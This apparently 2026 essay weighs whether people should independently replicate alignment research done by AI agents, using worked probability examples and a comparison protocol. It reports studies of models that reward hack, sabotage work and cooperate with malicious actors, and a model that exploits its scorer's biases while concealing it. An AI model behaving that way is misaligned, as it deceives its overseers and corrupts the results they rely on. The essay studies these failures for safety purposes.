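In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on the company's own coding tasks to study what happens when a model learns to reward hack, meaning that it gets a high score in training without doing the task properly. According to a summary in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, the models that learned to hack became misaligned on every evaluation the team ran, with behavior including cooperating with malicious actors and sabotaging work. Three remedies helped: preventing the hacking, using more varied safety training, and "inoculation prompting", in which the training prompt tells the model that hacking is acceptable.

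A safety decision could depend on this sort of result. A laboratory that can't stop its models from hacking might decide that inoculation prompting makes the problem tolerable. But nobody outside Anthropic could rerun the experiment, because the training tasks and the models' weights were private.

Sid Black and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute therefore rebuilt it with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026). They trained two sizes of Olmo-3 and two of GPT-OSS, ranging from 7 billion to 120 billion parameters, on programming contest problems. Like Anthropic, they introduced the models to reward hacks either by describing the hacks in the prompt or by training the models beforehand on invented documents about them. As far as they knew, nobody had reproduced the experiment with open tools before.

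In the replication, the models consistently learned to hack, and some became misaligned, with more egregious examples when the prompt described the hacks. But the misalignment was less consistent than in Anthropic's experiment. Since it happened in models from different companies, the replication supports the claim that reward hacking can lead to broader misalignment, but it is much weaker evidence that reward hacking reliably does so.

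We can't tell from the rebuild why the results differed. Black and colleagues used different models, tasks and training software, and they didn't know the details of Anthropic's. Any of these differences could be the cause. Someone with access to Anthropic's systems could change one thing at a time, but then the check would no longer be independent of the company.

*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* later tested a new design that used only reinforcement learning (training by reward), and found hacking without the severe misalignment. That suggests that hacking alone isn't enough to cause severe misalignment, and that something else in the earlier experiments contributed. It doesn't refute Anthropic's result, because a new design can fail to reproduce a result for many reasons. A laboratory that planned to rely on inoculation prompting would still have good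 reason to test it on its own models, since the severity of the misalignment differed between these experiments.

A second rebuild was instead meant to give others a model for testing auditing methods. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt a model that exploits biases in the system scoring it and conceals that it is doing so. In the original "auditing game", four teams of people had investigated such a model to find its hidden objective. The new version reproduced the behaviour and came with its training data. The team included people who had run the original game, and it published on Anthropic's own blog, so the rebuild wasn't an outside check. But it could make an excellent exercise for newcomers who haven't read the paper, because the people marking their work would know the answer.

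These replications were independent of the original experiments to varying degrees, but we shouldn't treat any of them as examples of unaided work. Researchers who trained models of this size in 2025 or 2026 probably had AI write at least some of the code.

### Checking research that agents did

In the best-known alignment result from AI agents, the agents closed 97 per cent of the gap between a weak supervisor's performance and a strong model's. No outside team appears to have replicated it, but Anthropic tested it in several ways. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes trying the agents' two best methods on tasks the agents had not seen. The more effective method closed 94 per cent of the gap in mathematics but only 47 per cent in coding. The gain disappeared on production models, as The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* emphasised.

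Two people who spent six weeks rebuilding the original experiment by hand might well have got 97 per cent too, since nothing suggests that the agents miscalculated it. The important problem was that the method didn't work elsewhere, and a faithful rebuild would have missed that. Anthropic found it by changing the test, and didn't need unaided researchers to do so.

This example fits awkwardly with the evidence rationale because it suggests that a new test is often worth more than having someone new run the same test. The case for unaided work is stronger when people also choose the test, so that they don't carry over the agents' blind spots.

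Anthropic's August 2026 report that agents had developed methods for reducing ten kinds of alignment failure would be a good newer result to try this on. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents hadn't trained on, in longer conversations designed to find bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced researchers had up to eight hours to develop their own methods, which did worse than the agents' best. Giving the agents human ideas to start from didn't help.

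People can check a method even if they couldn't have invented it. Two researchers could pick one of the ten failures, decide for themselves what it would look like in real use, and measure how often it happened with and without the agents' method. Ideally, they would write their test before looking at the agents' test. If the method lowered the benchmark score but didn't reduce the behaviour they cared about, Anthropic would learn something important.

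### Who should do the replicating

Heidari and Mohseni would let AI do independent replication because confirming a result doesn't by itself create new understanding, and because computational fields have too much to replicate by hand. A result that agents had found and replicated would count as "verified", but it would count as "understood" only once people could explain and dispute it. People would also have to step in when a check turned up a serious mistake, because they can't defend a corrected result unless they know what went wrong.

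This argument is convincing for reruns. If an agent can run a hundred papers' code overnight, it would be silly to have people do it. Anthropic argues similarly for automation in general, saying that time researchers spend on well-specified problems takes them away from vaguer work that needs human judgement.

The argument is less convincing for rebuilds and new designs in alignment. If Claude agents find a way to make Claude safer and other Claude agents replicate it, the check depends almost entirely on Claude. Heidari and Mohseni demand checks that don't depend wholly on the system in question, so they seem to need an exception here, though they don't make one.

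Using another company's agents would probably help a laboratory, but perhaps not much when the replication needs a new idea. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, asked 12 models from four companies to propose new hypotheses based on 102 scientific papers. They scored how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 as identical. On materials science papers, hypotheses from different companies' models averaged 0.64, compared with 0.72 for repeated answers from one model.

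They also estimated how many distinct ideas the answers contained. Ten hypotheses from a single model contained about 2.9 distinct ideas, while one hypothesis from each of ten models gave 3.6. For comparison, ten hypotheses about ten different papers contained 6.5. If designing a new test is like proposing a hypothesis, asking ten models for one each might produce only three or four distinct tests. But the experiment had no human participants, so it can't show that people would suggest anything different.

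Agents may also be poor at noticing when a replication has failed. Bisht and colleagues cite a study of more than 25,000 agent runs in which agents ignored evidence in 68 per cent of cases and revised their beliefs after contrary evidence in only 26 per cent. They also cite contradictory results from two similar benchmarks of agents' ability to reproduce research, so it is hard to say how good agents are at this. Newer models may do better.

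Bisht and colleagues want reproducing known results to become a core part of research training, even where a model has already predicted the outcome correctly. They argue that people will need practical experience to judge an AI system's surprising claims, and compare this to schools teaching arithmetic after calculators arrived. Their position is very close to Heidari and Mohseni's, although the two sound opposed. Bisht and colleagues expect AI systems to replicate papers reliably soon and would welcome them on review panels, as long as people make the final decision. Heidari and Mohseni think newcomers should still replicate work by hand for practice. The two groups differ mainly in how important they think that practice is.

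Neither paper shows that replication trains people better than other unaided work, and Bisht and colleagues describe this part of their discussion as speculative. Replication might work well because it produces plenty of errors to fix and gives the learner a published answer to aim for. But knowing the answer can undermine the exercise. A learner whose result falls short of the published figure will keep looking for bugs, while one who matches it may stop, even if their code is just as wrong. The published result may also be mistaken. For training, it is safer to choose experiments that other teams have already confirmed and to withhold the published figure until the learner finishes.

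The evidence rationale suggests the opposite choice, that people should give priority to replicating the AI-produced results on which safety decisions rest, especially those that nobody has checked. No published proposal seems to say exactly this. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) comes close. It argues that researchers should treat safety claims as provisional until they have survived determined attempts to break them, and that this work should earn at least as much reward as original discoveries. It notes that such attempts are rare in AI research, where people have little incentive to break published results. But it argues for hostile scrutiny, which AI agents could also provide.

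The evidence rationale seems right about which results deserve the most attention, but people should usually check those results with a new test. Rerunning the agents' code by hand would add almost nothing, and rebuilding the experiment would mostly catch coding mistakes.

Sometimes the best target is a measure that many results share. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to eventually invent their own measures of alignment and optimise against them. A flaw in such a measure would spread to every later study that used it. One good test of the measure might reveal the flaw, but replicating the studies with the same measure would not.

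### How many results to check, and which ones

Suppose agents have produced a large number of results, a share $q$ of them is wrong, and people check $k$ of them at random. If a check always catches a wrong result, the chance that all $k$ checks find nothing is $(1-q)^k$. The chance of finding at least one wrong result is therefore:

$$1-(1-q)^k$$

If 10 per cent of the results are wrong, ten checks have a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one error, and 22 checks have a 90 per cent chance. If only 2 per cent are wrong, it takes 114 checks to reach 90 per cent.

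Real checks miss things. If each check catches a wrong result with probability $c$, we replace $q$ with $cq$. With 10 per cent of results wrong, this gives:

| Chance that a check catches a wrong result | Chance that ten checks find at least one | Checks needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 65% | 22 |
| 80% | 57% | 28 |
| 50% | 40% | 45 |
| 25% | 22% | 91 |

Nobody knows which row is right for alignment research, and the answer will differ between reruns, rebuilds and new designs. Bowkis and colleagues suggest an exercise that could help to measure it. One team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers, and another team tries to find them with agents' help. A laboratory could add a team that searches unaided and compare how many errors the aided and unaided teams catch.

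The calculation assumes that results are wrong independently of each other. If one shared flaw makes them wrong, as in the earlier example of the ten AI studies, the number of checks hardly matters, because one check that can detect the flaw is enough and any number of rebuilds that inherit it will miss it.

A failed replication can also be a false alarm. Suppose that people fail to replicate 20 per cent of correct results, because the paper left something out or they made a mistake, and that they catch half of the wrong ones. If ten of 100 results were wrong, they would report 18 false alarms and five real errors, so each failure would need further work before anyone acted on it.

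A run of successful replications isn't very reassuring either. If a quarter of all results were wrong, ten chosen at random would still all pass a perfect check about 6 per cent of the time. If 10 per cent were wrong, all ten would pass 35 per cent of the time.

If each rebuild takes two people six weeks, 22 rebuilds would take 264 person-weeks, or more than five years of work for one person. Few laboratories would spend that much time for a 90 per cent chance of finding one wrong result, which might not matter. So people who replicate results unaided will have to choose them carefully.

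A reasonable rule is to start with the checks that would prevent the most harm on average per week of work. The average harm a check prevents is the chance that the result is wrong, times the chance that the check would catch the error, times the harm that would follow if the laboratory relied on the result.

Suppose a safety assessment cites 100 results and depends heavily on five of them. An error in any of those five would do 50 units of harm, while an error in any of the other 95 would do one unit. If every result has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong and checks are perfect, checking the five important ones prevents 25 units of harm on average, compared with about 1.7 for checking five at random.

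The important results may already have had more scrutiny, so suppose that each has only a 4 per cent chance of being wrong. Checking all five would then find an error 18 per cent of the time, while five random checks would find one about 40 per cent of the time. But checking the important results would still prevent ten units of harm, compared with about one unit for random checks. In this example, random checks would prevent more harm only if the important results were wrong less than about 0.2 per cent of the time.

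The advantage disappears if nobody knows which results matter. People should probably choose those results themselves, since an agent would be judging its own evidence. Choosing important results also does little good if no available check could show that they were wrong, as is probably true of some claims about how a much more capable model would behave.

Random checks also give an estimate of how often results are wrong in general, which a hand-picked sample can't do. They are hard to predict too, which matters because researchers may take less care over results they know nobody will check.

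A laboratory could have agents rerun every result and rebuild a random sample, since they can do this with few resources. People could then design new tests for the few results that the safety assessment depends on most. People should also repeat a handful of the agents' replications, chosen at random, because otherwise nobody would know how many errors the agents had missed.

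## Keeping the work unaided and comparing it with AI results

Researchers who check an agent's result by hand will still search the web, import other people's code and read papers, and AI helped produce much of what they find. Nobody could do unaided work if "unaided" meant untouched by AI, so a laboratory that reserves a problem has to decide which help to rule out. That depends on why it reserved the problem. If the aim is practice, the harmful help is any that does the thinking a person is supposed to be learning. If the aim is evidence, it is any that could introduce an error the AI studies also contain.

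### What counts as AI help

Nobody seems to have published separate boundaries for practice and evidence, but this reasoning suggests something like the following:

| Kind of help | If the aim is practice | If the aim is evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Code completion | Allow it for routine code, but not for the part being practised | Switch off any tool that uses a language model |
| AI summaries in search results | Allow them for looking up commands | Hide them and read the original pages |
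| Libraries partly written by AI | Allow them | Allow them, but test the functions the result depends on |
| Papers written with AI | Allow them, except solutions to the problem | Allow them, except AI studies of the reserved question |
| Ideas from earlier AI conversations | Ignore them, unless AI gave away the solution | Write them down at the start, and choose people who have few |
| AI marking of a model's answers | Allow it, unless marking is the skill being practised | Mark the answers by hand |

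The two boundaries differ most for routine code. A completion tool that fills in a plotting command saves a newcomer some typing and probably doesn't make any judgement for them. But many of the AI-written programs in Ron and colleagues' experiment used the wrong circle to decide whether three points were close together. That mistake takes only a few lines of code, and a completion tool might well suggest the same ones. A researcher who accepted them would copy the agents' error into a supposedly independent check.

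In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tested how AI affected the speed of 16 experienced programmers. On tasks without AI, they barred completion tools based on language models but allowed other completion tools and search engines, although some search engines use AI. That was reasonable for measuring speed, but it would be riskier when unaided work serves as evidence to compare with AI results. Someone who searches for ways to tell whether a model recognises a test may get an AI summary containing a ready-made experiment, perhaps the one the agents used.

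Nobody can avoid AI-written libraries for long. METR (2026), the research organisation behind that trial, reported in February that the AI tool Claude Code had written about 4 per cent of the changes programmers save on the code-sharing site GitHub. When the two studies are compared as evidence, whether both use the same library matters more than who wrote it, because a bug in a shared library would mislead both.

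Papers can contain AI's ideas as well as its prose. Heidari and Mohseni disclose that Heidari wrote the thesis and first draft of their paper without AI. They also disclose that the wording of their two-part test for delegating research came from Claude's suggestions, with minor changes. Refusing to read such papers would cut researchers off from their field, but they can wait to read AI studies of the reserved question until they have written down their own answer.

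Alignment researchers have to run language models because that is what they study, so asking a model 500 questions and recording its answers doesn't count as AI help. Using a second model to judge which answers were lies does count. People will be tempted to allow it because marking 500 answers by hand is tedious. But Kim and colleagues found that AI judges tend to accept wrong answers that they would have given themselves, so this could bring back the kind of error that the unaided study is meant to avoid.

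### What a written policy can do

Ntampaka, Burke-Spolaor and colleagues argue in *How to Craft the Right Language AI Policy For Your Research Group* (2026) that no single policy suits every group. Writing about astronomy, they describe four deliberately exaggerated types of laboratory, two of which roughly match the two rationales for reserving problems. The "Craftsmanship" laboratory wants to develop capable scientists, so it discourages autonomous agents and AI-drafted papers, and generally expects people to attempt a task before they consult AI. The "Trustworthiness" laboratory wants reliable results, and allows agents and AI drafting with restrictions or checks.

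The Trustworthiness laboratory generally uses AI for debugging, while the Craftsmanship laboratory restricts it. The laboratory that cares most about reliable results is therefore more permissive than the one that cares most about skill, the opposite of the table above. The Trustworthiness laboratory is more permissive because it plans to verify what AI produces. A problem reserved for evidence is meant for cases where such checks might miss the error.

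Ntampaka and colleagues also include a policy that the Chesapeake ML-Astro Research Group adopted in early 2025. It bans no particular tools. Before members use AI output in their research, they should be able to answer yes to five questions, such as whether they would stake their professional reputation on it and whether they have the expertise to evaluate it critically. These are good questions, but a capable researcher could answer yes to all five after an agent had done the whole project. A group with a policy like this would still need a separate rule for each reserved problem, stating who is working on it, until when, and what help they have agreed to do without.

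### Whether people keep to the rules

Heidari and Mohseni doubt that rules like this can work in private. If AI is better at research than people, researchers will badly want to use it, and nobody can see whether someone formed an interpretation before or after asking a model. They would limit rules about process to settings where others can watch, such as courses, examinations and supervised training. Elsewhere, they would test what people can do without AI. A doctoral student might defend their methods aloud, analyse data live and criticise a paper they haven't seen.

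This suits the skill rationale very well, since it hardly matters whether someone who can do all of that once asked Claude for help. It doesn't suit the evidence rationale, because a researcher might take a plausible but mistaken idea from an agent, come to understand it thoroughly, and defend it to experts who also find it plausible. They would pass the test with the agent's mistake still in their study. A laboratory that wants independent evidence needs to know how people did the work as well as whether they understand it.

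Keeping the work unaided is difficult, but experiments show that it isn't hopeless. Becker and colleagues paid their programmers $150 an hour, asked them to record their screens, and found three instances of cheating in 54 recordings. Shen and Tamkin watched the recordings of everyone in their main trial, though the tasks were short. Two people working full time for six weeks would produce about 480 hours of video, so a laboratory could realistically watch only a sample.

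Most of the other evidence comes from people who take part in online studies for small payments. In the randomised experiment *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), an estimated 13 per cent of the group assigned to work without AI used it anyway. The researchers had direct evidence for 6 per cent and inferred the rest from sudden jumps in word count after people left the page. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* analysed the keystrokes of 928 participants on the recruitment site Prolific. About 9 per cent submitted answers that appeared to come from AI or another outside source, despite measures to deter this.

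Asking people not to use AI may help a little. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) suspected 8 per cent of Prolific participants of using AI when nobody had asked them not to, and none of the 50 who had been asked. The difference could easily have been due to chance. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) both asked people not to use AI and showed them the text as an image so that they couldn't copy it. Estimated AI use fell from 27.6 to 15.9 per cent. Only 11 of the 31 people with the clearest signs of AI use admitted it.

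Salaried researchers who believe in a project would probably comply more often than strangers filling in a survey, but they would have to comply for much longer. If each of two researchers had a 2 per cent chance of slipping on any working day, the chance of at least one slip in six weeks would be about 70 per cent. The 2 per cent is invented, but a laboratory should probably expect slips and plan for them.

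Most slips wouldn't ruin the evidence. In the earlier example, an unaided study that couldn't share the AI studies' flaw reduced the chance of danger from 2.4 to 1.0 per cent. If there were a 13 per cent chance that the researchers had picked up the flaw from an AI system, the study would still reduce it to about 1.2 per cent. A slip does more damage when nobody knows about it, because colleagues can't judge whether AI supplied a forgotten command or the central idea.

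So people should be able to admit a slip without getting into trouble. Ntampaka and colleagues argue that, for AI use in general, people will only disclose honestly if it is safe to do so, and that a group shouldn't treat transparency as surveillance. They also warn against AI-text detectors, citing a study in which seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61 per cent of texts by non-native English speakers. Technical barriers can also backfire. Veselovsky and colleagues point out that blocking copy and paste removes one of the best signs that someone has used AI, and may make people less willing to admit it.

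A reasonable arrangement might be for the researchers to use a separate computer account without AI tools, keep a short daily log, and explain their choices in a conversation at the end. Xu and Malkin suggest platforms with locked-down browsers, like those in some online exams, and screen recording as a last resort. Neither would catch someone who used a phone. Either is probably excessive for a laboratory that trusts its staff, unless a major safety decision depends on the result.

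### When people would rather not take part

Reluctance may be a bigger problem than cheating. METR repeated its trial with 57 programmers from August 2025 and found that more of them than before didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them unaided. One finished none of the tasks assigned to be done unaided, and another compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to Uber.

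METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put some people off. It still thinks the main reason was that programmers expected more from AI than before.

If researchers could choose their own reserved problems, they would probably pick the ones where AI helps least. That would defeat much of the purpose, since the problems most worth reserving for evidence include ones that agents already work on. METR is considering shorter and more intensive experiments, higher pay, and fixed tasks instead of ones that people choose. A laboratory could likewise assign the problems and set a firm end date, since researchers would accept six weeks without an agent much more easily than an indefinite ban.

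### When someone else's AI solves the problem

A reserve binds only the organisation that sets it up. Anyone else can give the same question to an agent and publish the answer. Heidari and Mohseni note that in October 2026 OpenAI released a large set of new results in mathematics and theoretical computer science from an internal model. A mathematician who had been saving one of those problems to solve unaided would have found the answer already published, even if their own department had agreed to reserve it.

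Nobody seems to have published rules for what to do when an AI's solution is published while people are still working on a reserved problem. If the aim is practice, the researcher can carry on and avoid the solution. If the aim is evidence, the problem stops being reserved once the people working on it have seen the AI's answer. Saving and dating their notes as they go would give them at least a partial answer from before publication. They could also carry on without reading about the solution, but that gets harder as more of their colleagues hear about it.

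Publishing the human answer causes a similar problem for later comparisons. Later models may train on it, and if their agents then reach the same conclusion, that will mean very little. A laboratory can delay publication until its agents have answered, or longer if it wants to put the same question to later models. In the meantime, it can publish a cryptographic hash of the answer, a short code that would change if anyone edited the file. The hash doesn't reveal the answer, but it lets the laboratory prove later that the answer existed at that date.

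Private problem sets give stronger protection than a public list of reserved problems, which might attract people who would enjoy solving them with agents. If a question is about an unreleased model, outsiders can't answer it because they can't run the model. The laboratory's own agents still could, so the laboratory has to keep the question out of their task lists and any files they read.

Outsiders can't find mistakes in safety research that is kept secret, and other developers need to know if the answer reveals a danger. Any delay in sharing the work should therefore have an end date, and the laboratory should share it sooner if the result is urgent.

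### Comparing the two answers

Suppose the laboratory has managed all this, and wants to compare unaided work with AI work on whether its lie detector can be trusted on a new model. It could proceed like this:

1. Fix the question and the measure. For example, the claim might be that the detector catches at least 80 per cent of the model's lies while flagging no more than 5 per cent of its honest answers. The laboratory also decides how big a gap between the two results would count as a disagreement.
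2. Run the human and AI work separately. Both sides get the same model and detector, but neither sees the other's test questions, code or notes, and somebody other than the two researchers instructs the agents.
3. Seal the human answer. The researchers give a colleague outside both teams their estimate, how confident they are, their reasons, their code and a list of any AI help.
4. Seal the AI answer in the same form.
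5. Open both together and compare the reasons as well as the numbers.
6. Investigate any disagreement without assuming that either side is right.

No source proposes this whole procedure, and nobody seems to have tested it. The first step follows common experimental practice. Becker and colleagues had programmers define each task before learning whether they could use AI for it, so that AI couldn't change what counted as the task. Shen and Tamkin registered their marking scheme in advance. Knight and Leveson kept their programmers apart in the 1980s. Heidari and Mohseni recommend letting people answer first as good practice for interpreting results. None of these sources proposes sealing both answers, opening them together, or handling disagreements in this way.

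The laboratory fixes the claim, but each side designs its own test, so that one flawed set of questions can't mislead both.

People answer first to avoid anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a number or judgement they have already seen. Heidari and Mohseni cite a study of AI suggestions in mammogram reading as evidence. In research, anchoring can work through small decisions that each seem reasonable. Suppose the researchers get the model to tell 80 outright lies and 20 half-truths, and the detector catches 72 of the lies but only four of the half-truths. The detector catches 76 per cent and fails if half-truths count as lies, but catches 90 per cent and passes if they don't. Both choices are defensible, and nobody settled the question in advance. Researchers who already know that the agents got 91 per cent will find it easy to decide that half-truths don't count.

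The agents shouldn't see the human answer either, but that mistake is easier to fix because the laboratory can start a fresh copy of an agent that has never seen the answer, while a person can't choose to forget one. In principle, it doesn't matter which side finishes first if both answers stay sealed. But agents may finish in a day, and colleagues tend to talk about interesting results, so people still working on the problem could hear the agents' answer.

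Now suppose the researchers did count half-truths, so the sealed answers are 76 per cent from the researchers and 91 per cent from the agents. A good first step is to run each side's code on the other side's questions. If both versions of the code give about 76 per cent on the researchers' questions and about 91 per cent on the agents' questions, the code isn't causing the difference. Someone can then read the questions and notice that the agents tested only outright lies. Neither side miscalculated, and the laboratory has to decide whether it needs a detector that catches half-truths.

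It would help if the person investigating didn't know which answer came from the AI. Xu and Malkin's raters could often recognise AI-written survey answers, so a colleague may have to put both answers into the same plain format first. The laboratory should also keep the original answers on record, because any revision the researchers make after seeing the AI result is no longer independent, even if it improves the answer.

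### What agreement and disagreement show

Agreement is reassuring only to the extent that the two sides would have made different mistakes. Suppose that people and agents each get a yes-or-no question wrong 20 per cent of the time:

| | Errors are independent | People are wrong half the time when the agents are |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64% | 70% |
| Both wrong | 4% | 10% |
| They disagree | 32% | 20% |
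| Chance that an agreed answer is wrong | 6% | 12.5% |

When people and AI agents share more errors, they agree more often, and each agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is right. So a laboratory whose people and agents nearly always agree shouldn't conclude from this alone that both are reliable. It should check whether they reached their answers in different ways.

If the two sides disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one is wrong, but the disagreement alone isn't enough to tell which. In this example, the human answer is wrong in half of the disagreements and the AI answer is wrong in the other half, so always siding with the people would be no better than tossing a coin. If agents have a better record on similar questions, the laboratory should lean towards their answer while it investigates. With numerical estimates, both sides may be wrong.

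Finding the cause is often more useful than settling the original question. If the agents misjudged the detector because they tested only outright lies, their other studies may have the same gap, and the laboratory can check them. If the researchers made the mistake, they get clear feedback on a difficult judgement.

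## What a reserve costs and what could replace it

The simplest objection to a reserve is that alignment researchers can't spare the time. Two good researchers who spend a week testing a lie detector by hand could have spent that week directing AI agents.

### Why some people would reserve nothing

Carlsmith's case for automation is also the main case against a reserve. He describes two feedback loops, in which AI speeds up the development of more capable AI and the work of making AI safe. If the first loop accelerates while the second still depends on human work, he thinks the situation looks like "a recipe for disaster", unless making AI safe turns out to take little work or developers hold back.

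He also considers the alternatives to automation. Alignment might be easy, AI progress might be slow, governments might arrange a long pause, or AI might help create emulated human brains that could do the research quickly. He thinks it would be unwise to count on any of these.

Another objection is that AI will end up doing the work anyway. Carlsmith argues that if people could build an aligned superintelligence by themselves, they could also build AI that safely does alignment research as well as top experts, since that is no harder, and then use it for the rest of the job. If he is right, someone who spends this year learning to build lie detectors by hand may be training for a job that won't exist in a few years.

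These are good arguments against doing most alignment research by hand, but a reserve might take only 5 per cent of researchers' time. Carlsmith also thinks people will still matter once AI can do research at that level. They could evaluate the agents' work as it appears and step in only when they find a problem. He accepts that talk of handing the job to AI could make people complacent, but says human labour matters a great deal, especially in the lead-up to automation.

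Carlsmith also says automation could fail for lack of data, because alignment is a young field with few examples of good work and few experts to give feedback. He doesn't propose a reserve, but one would produce some examples and perhaps some experts.

Speed also helps only if the research is right. If automated studies contain the undetected mistakes that worry Bowkis and colleagues, the developer would reach wrong conclusions sooner.

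### When urgency should win

Heidari and Mohseni consider a medical version of the objection, in which AI could find a cure years sooner and more patients would die if people had to lead the research. They reply that their test doesn't stop anyone from using a treatment before they understand it, as doctors did with general anaesthesia for more than a century and still do with lithium. They also repeat their point about correcting failures and add that, in the extreme, humanity's survival depends on people being able to rebuild or replace the systems they rely on.

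They admit that this doesn't remove the cost, since resources spent on understanding results that already work can't go towards finding new ones.

The comparison with anaesthesia doesn't fit alignment very well. A clinical trial can show that a drug works in the kind of patients who will take it, but alignment researchers have no safe equivalent for the most important questions. A laboratory that releases a model first and tries to understand it later takes a much bigger risk than a doctor who prescribes lithium.

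Heidari and Mohseni also concede that speed sometimes matters more than understanding. In an emergency, they would let researchers delegate the investigation and interpretation wholly to AI, under four conditions:

- The stakes are exceptional.
- The people affected, or their legitimate representatives, make the decision democratically.
- Someone discloses that the usual requirement no longer applies.
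- The results get priority when people later try to understand them.

A laboratory could write a similar exception into its rules for reserved problems, such as suspending a reserve if a model already in use starts causing serious harm. But every month can feel exceptional to a company competing with others. The condition about who decides would help most with this, though no laboratory can meet it by asking its own managers. It could at least require someone outside the project to approve each suspension and record the reason.

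### Ten failures that agents reduced

The case against a reserve is stronger if agents do better research than people. The best evidence that they sometimes do is the Anthropic study of ten alignment failures mentioned earlier (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*).

The agents worked on the failures one at a time:

- sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief)
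- obeying harmful requests disguised to get past safety training
- following instructions hidden in material the model is reading
- power seeking
- deception
- hallucination
- social bias
- privacy violations
- reward hacking
- concealing uncertainty.

For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, applied it to a small model for about half an hour, and shared the score with the other agents.

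The score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved on each benchmark:

$$\text{share closed}=\frac{\text{score after training}-\text{score before}}{1-\text{score before}}$$

If a model was honest 60 per cent of the time before training and 80 per cent afterwards, the method closed half the gap to 100 per cent. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of their scores (for three scores, the cube root of their product). Scores of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.47 but a geometric mean of 0.34. If a method made no progress on one benchmark, its overall score was zero, so agents couldn't succeed by ignoring the hard ones. Chen and colleagues also disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

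The 28 human researchers in the comparison contributed 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten failures. They had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of these failures. They had up to eight hours per idea to describe a training method and its data in a web form. The concept had to be their own, but they could use AI to find papers and write up the idea, so their work was not unaided in the sense a reserve needs.

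Chen and colleagues then implemented the ideas and scored them the same way. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to surpass it. On three of the seven, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero.

Chen and colleagues caution against treating this as a direct contest, mainly because the human researchers couldn't run their methods, see what went wrong and try again. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scores, and chance variation tends to inflate the highest score. They add that researchers at leading laboratories might do better with more time and stronger incentives. They think the results support a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people refine what the agents find.

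Agents were still much cheaper than human researchers, at about $4 an hour compared with $150. At those rates, five agents running for the full 48 hours would cost $960, not counting the computers that trained the models, while eight hours of one researcher's time would cost $1,200. A laboratory that reserved this sort of problem for people would probably pay more and get a worse method.

The agents have also begun work closer to the later job that critics of a reserve have in mind. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 brought that version's score on an automated audit of the ten failures to 65 per cent, while the released Opus 4.8 scored 72 per cent. The audit covers much less than a developer would need to know about a model's safety.

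These results depended on good benchmarks. When agents tried to improve a model's score on a single benchmark for hidden instructions, their best method closed 71 per cent of the gap on that benchmark but only 2 per cent on a second, and it made the model worse on a third. Chen and colleagues therefore limit their claim to failures that people can already measure. An earlier version on Anthropic's blog had a broader title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

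### Two questions that agents couldn't answer

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents two research questions that had no score to improve. Both came from papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but had not yet made public. One was about the personas language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that analyses tables receives data unlike its training data.

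The agents had six days, $3,000 of AI usage and money for computing. They did all the engineering without help, including running hundreds of experiments and fixing machines that crashed. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed both results as they would conference submissions and rejected them, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents started with reasonable hypotheses, similar to the original authors' early ideas, then abandoned them after weak tests on small datasets that the agents had picked or made up themselves. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. AI reviewers pointed out many of the problems that the human experts later raised, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both agents finished with more than half of their AI budget unspent.

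Two questions are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approaches. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the experiment with newer models, which may do better.

The main experiments in both studies used Claude Opus 4.8, so the difference in results probably comes more from the tasks than from the model. Chen and colleagues' agents found out after every attempt whether they were getting closer, while Kirgis and colleagues' agents had to decide for themselves whether an experiment had failed because of a bad idea or a bad test. For now, a laboratory would therefore probably lose much less by reserving an open-ended question than by reserving one with a good benchmark.

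More intelligent models may not remove the difficulty. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a 2026 position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that structural barriers hold back automated alignment research more than a lack of intelligence does, and that progress depends on building institutional capacity. It disputes the idea that alignment research will speed up automatically as AI becomes more capable, which some researchers and forecasters have used to argue that most alignment work will happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months.

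If that is right, giving every researcher more agents will speed up safety work less than Carlsmith's argument suggests. That is a reason to start training people early to review research and make decisions, since laboratories can't produce experienced reviewers in the middle of a six-month rush. It doesn't follow that laboratories should reserve problems, because a reserve uses people they also need for reviews and decisions.

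### How much output a reserve would cost

A simple calculation gives a rough idea of the cost. Suppose a researcher produces one unit of work an hour unaided and $m$ units with AI. A team that always uses AI produces $m$ units for each hour a person works. If the team spends a share $f$ of its time unaided, it produces $f+(1-f)m$ instead. The share of its output that it loses is:

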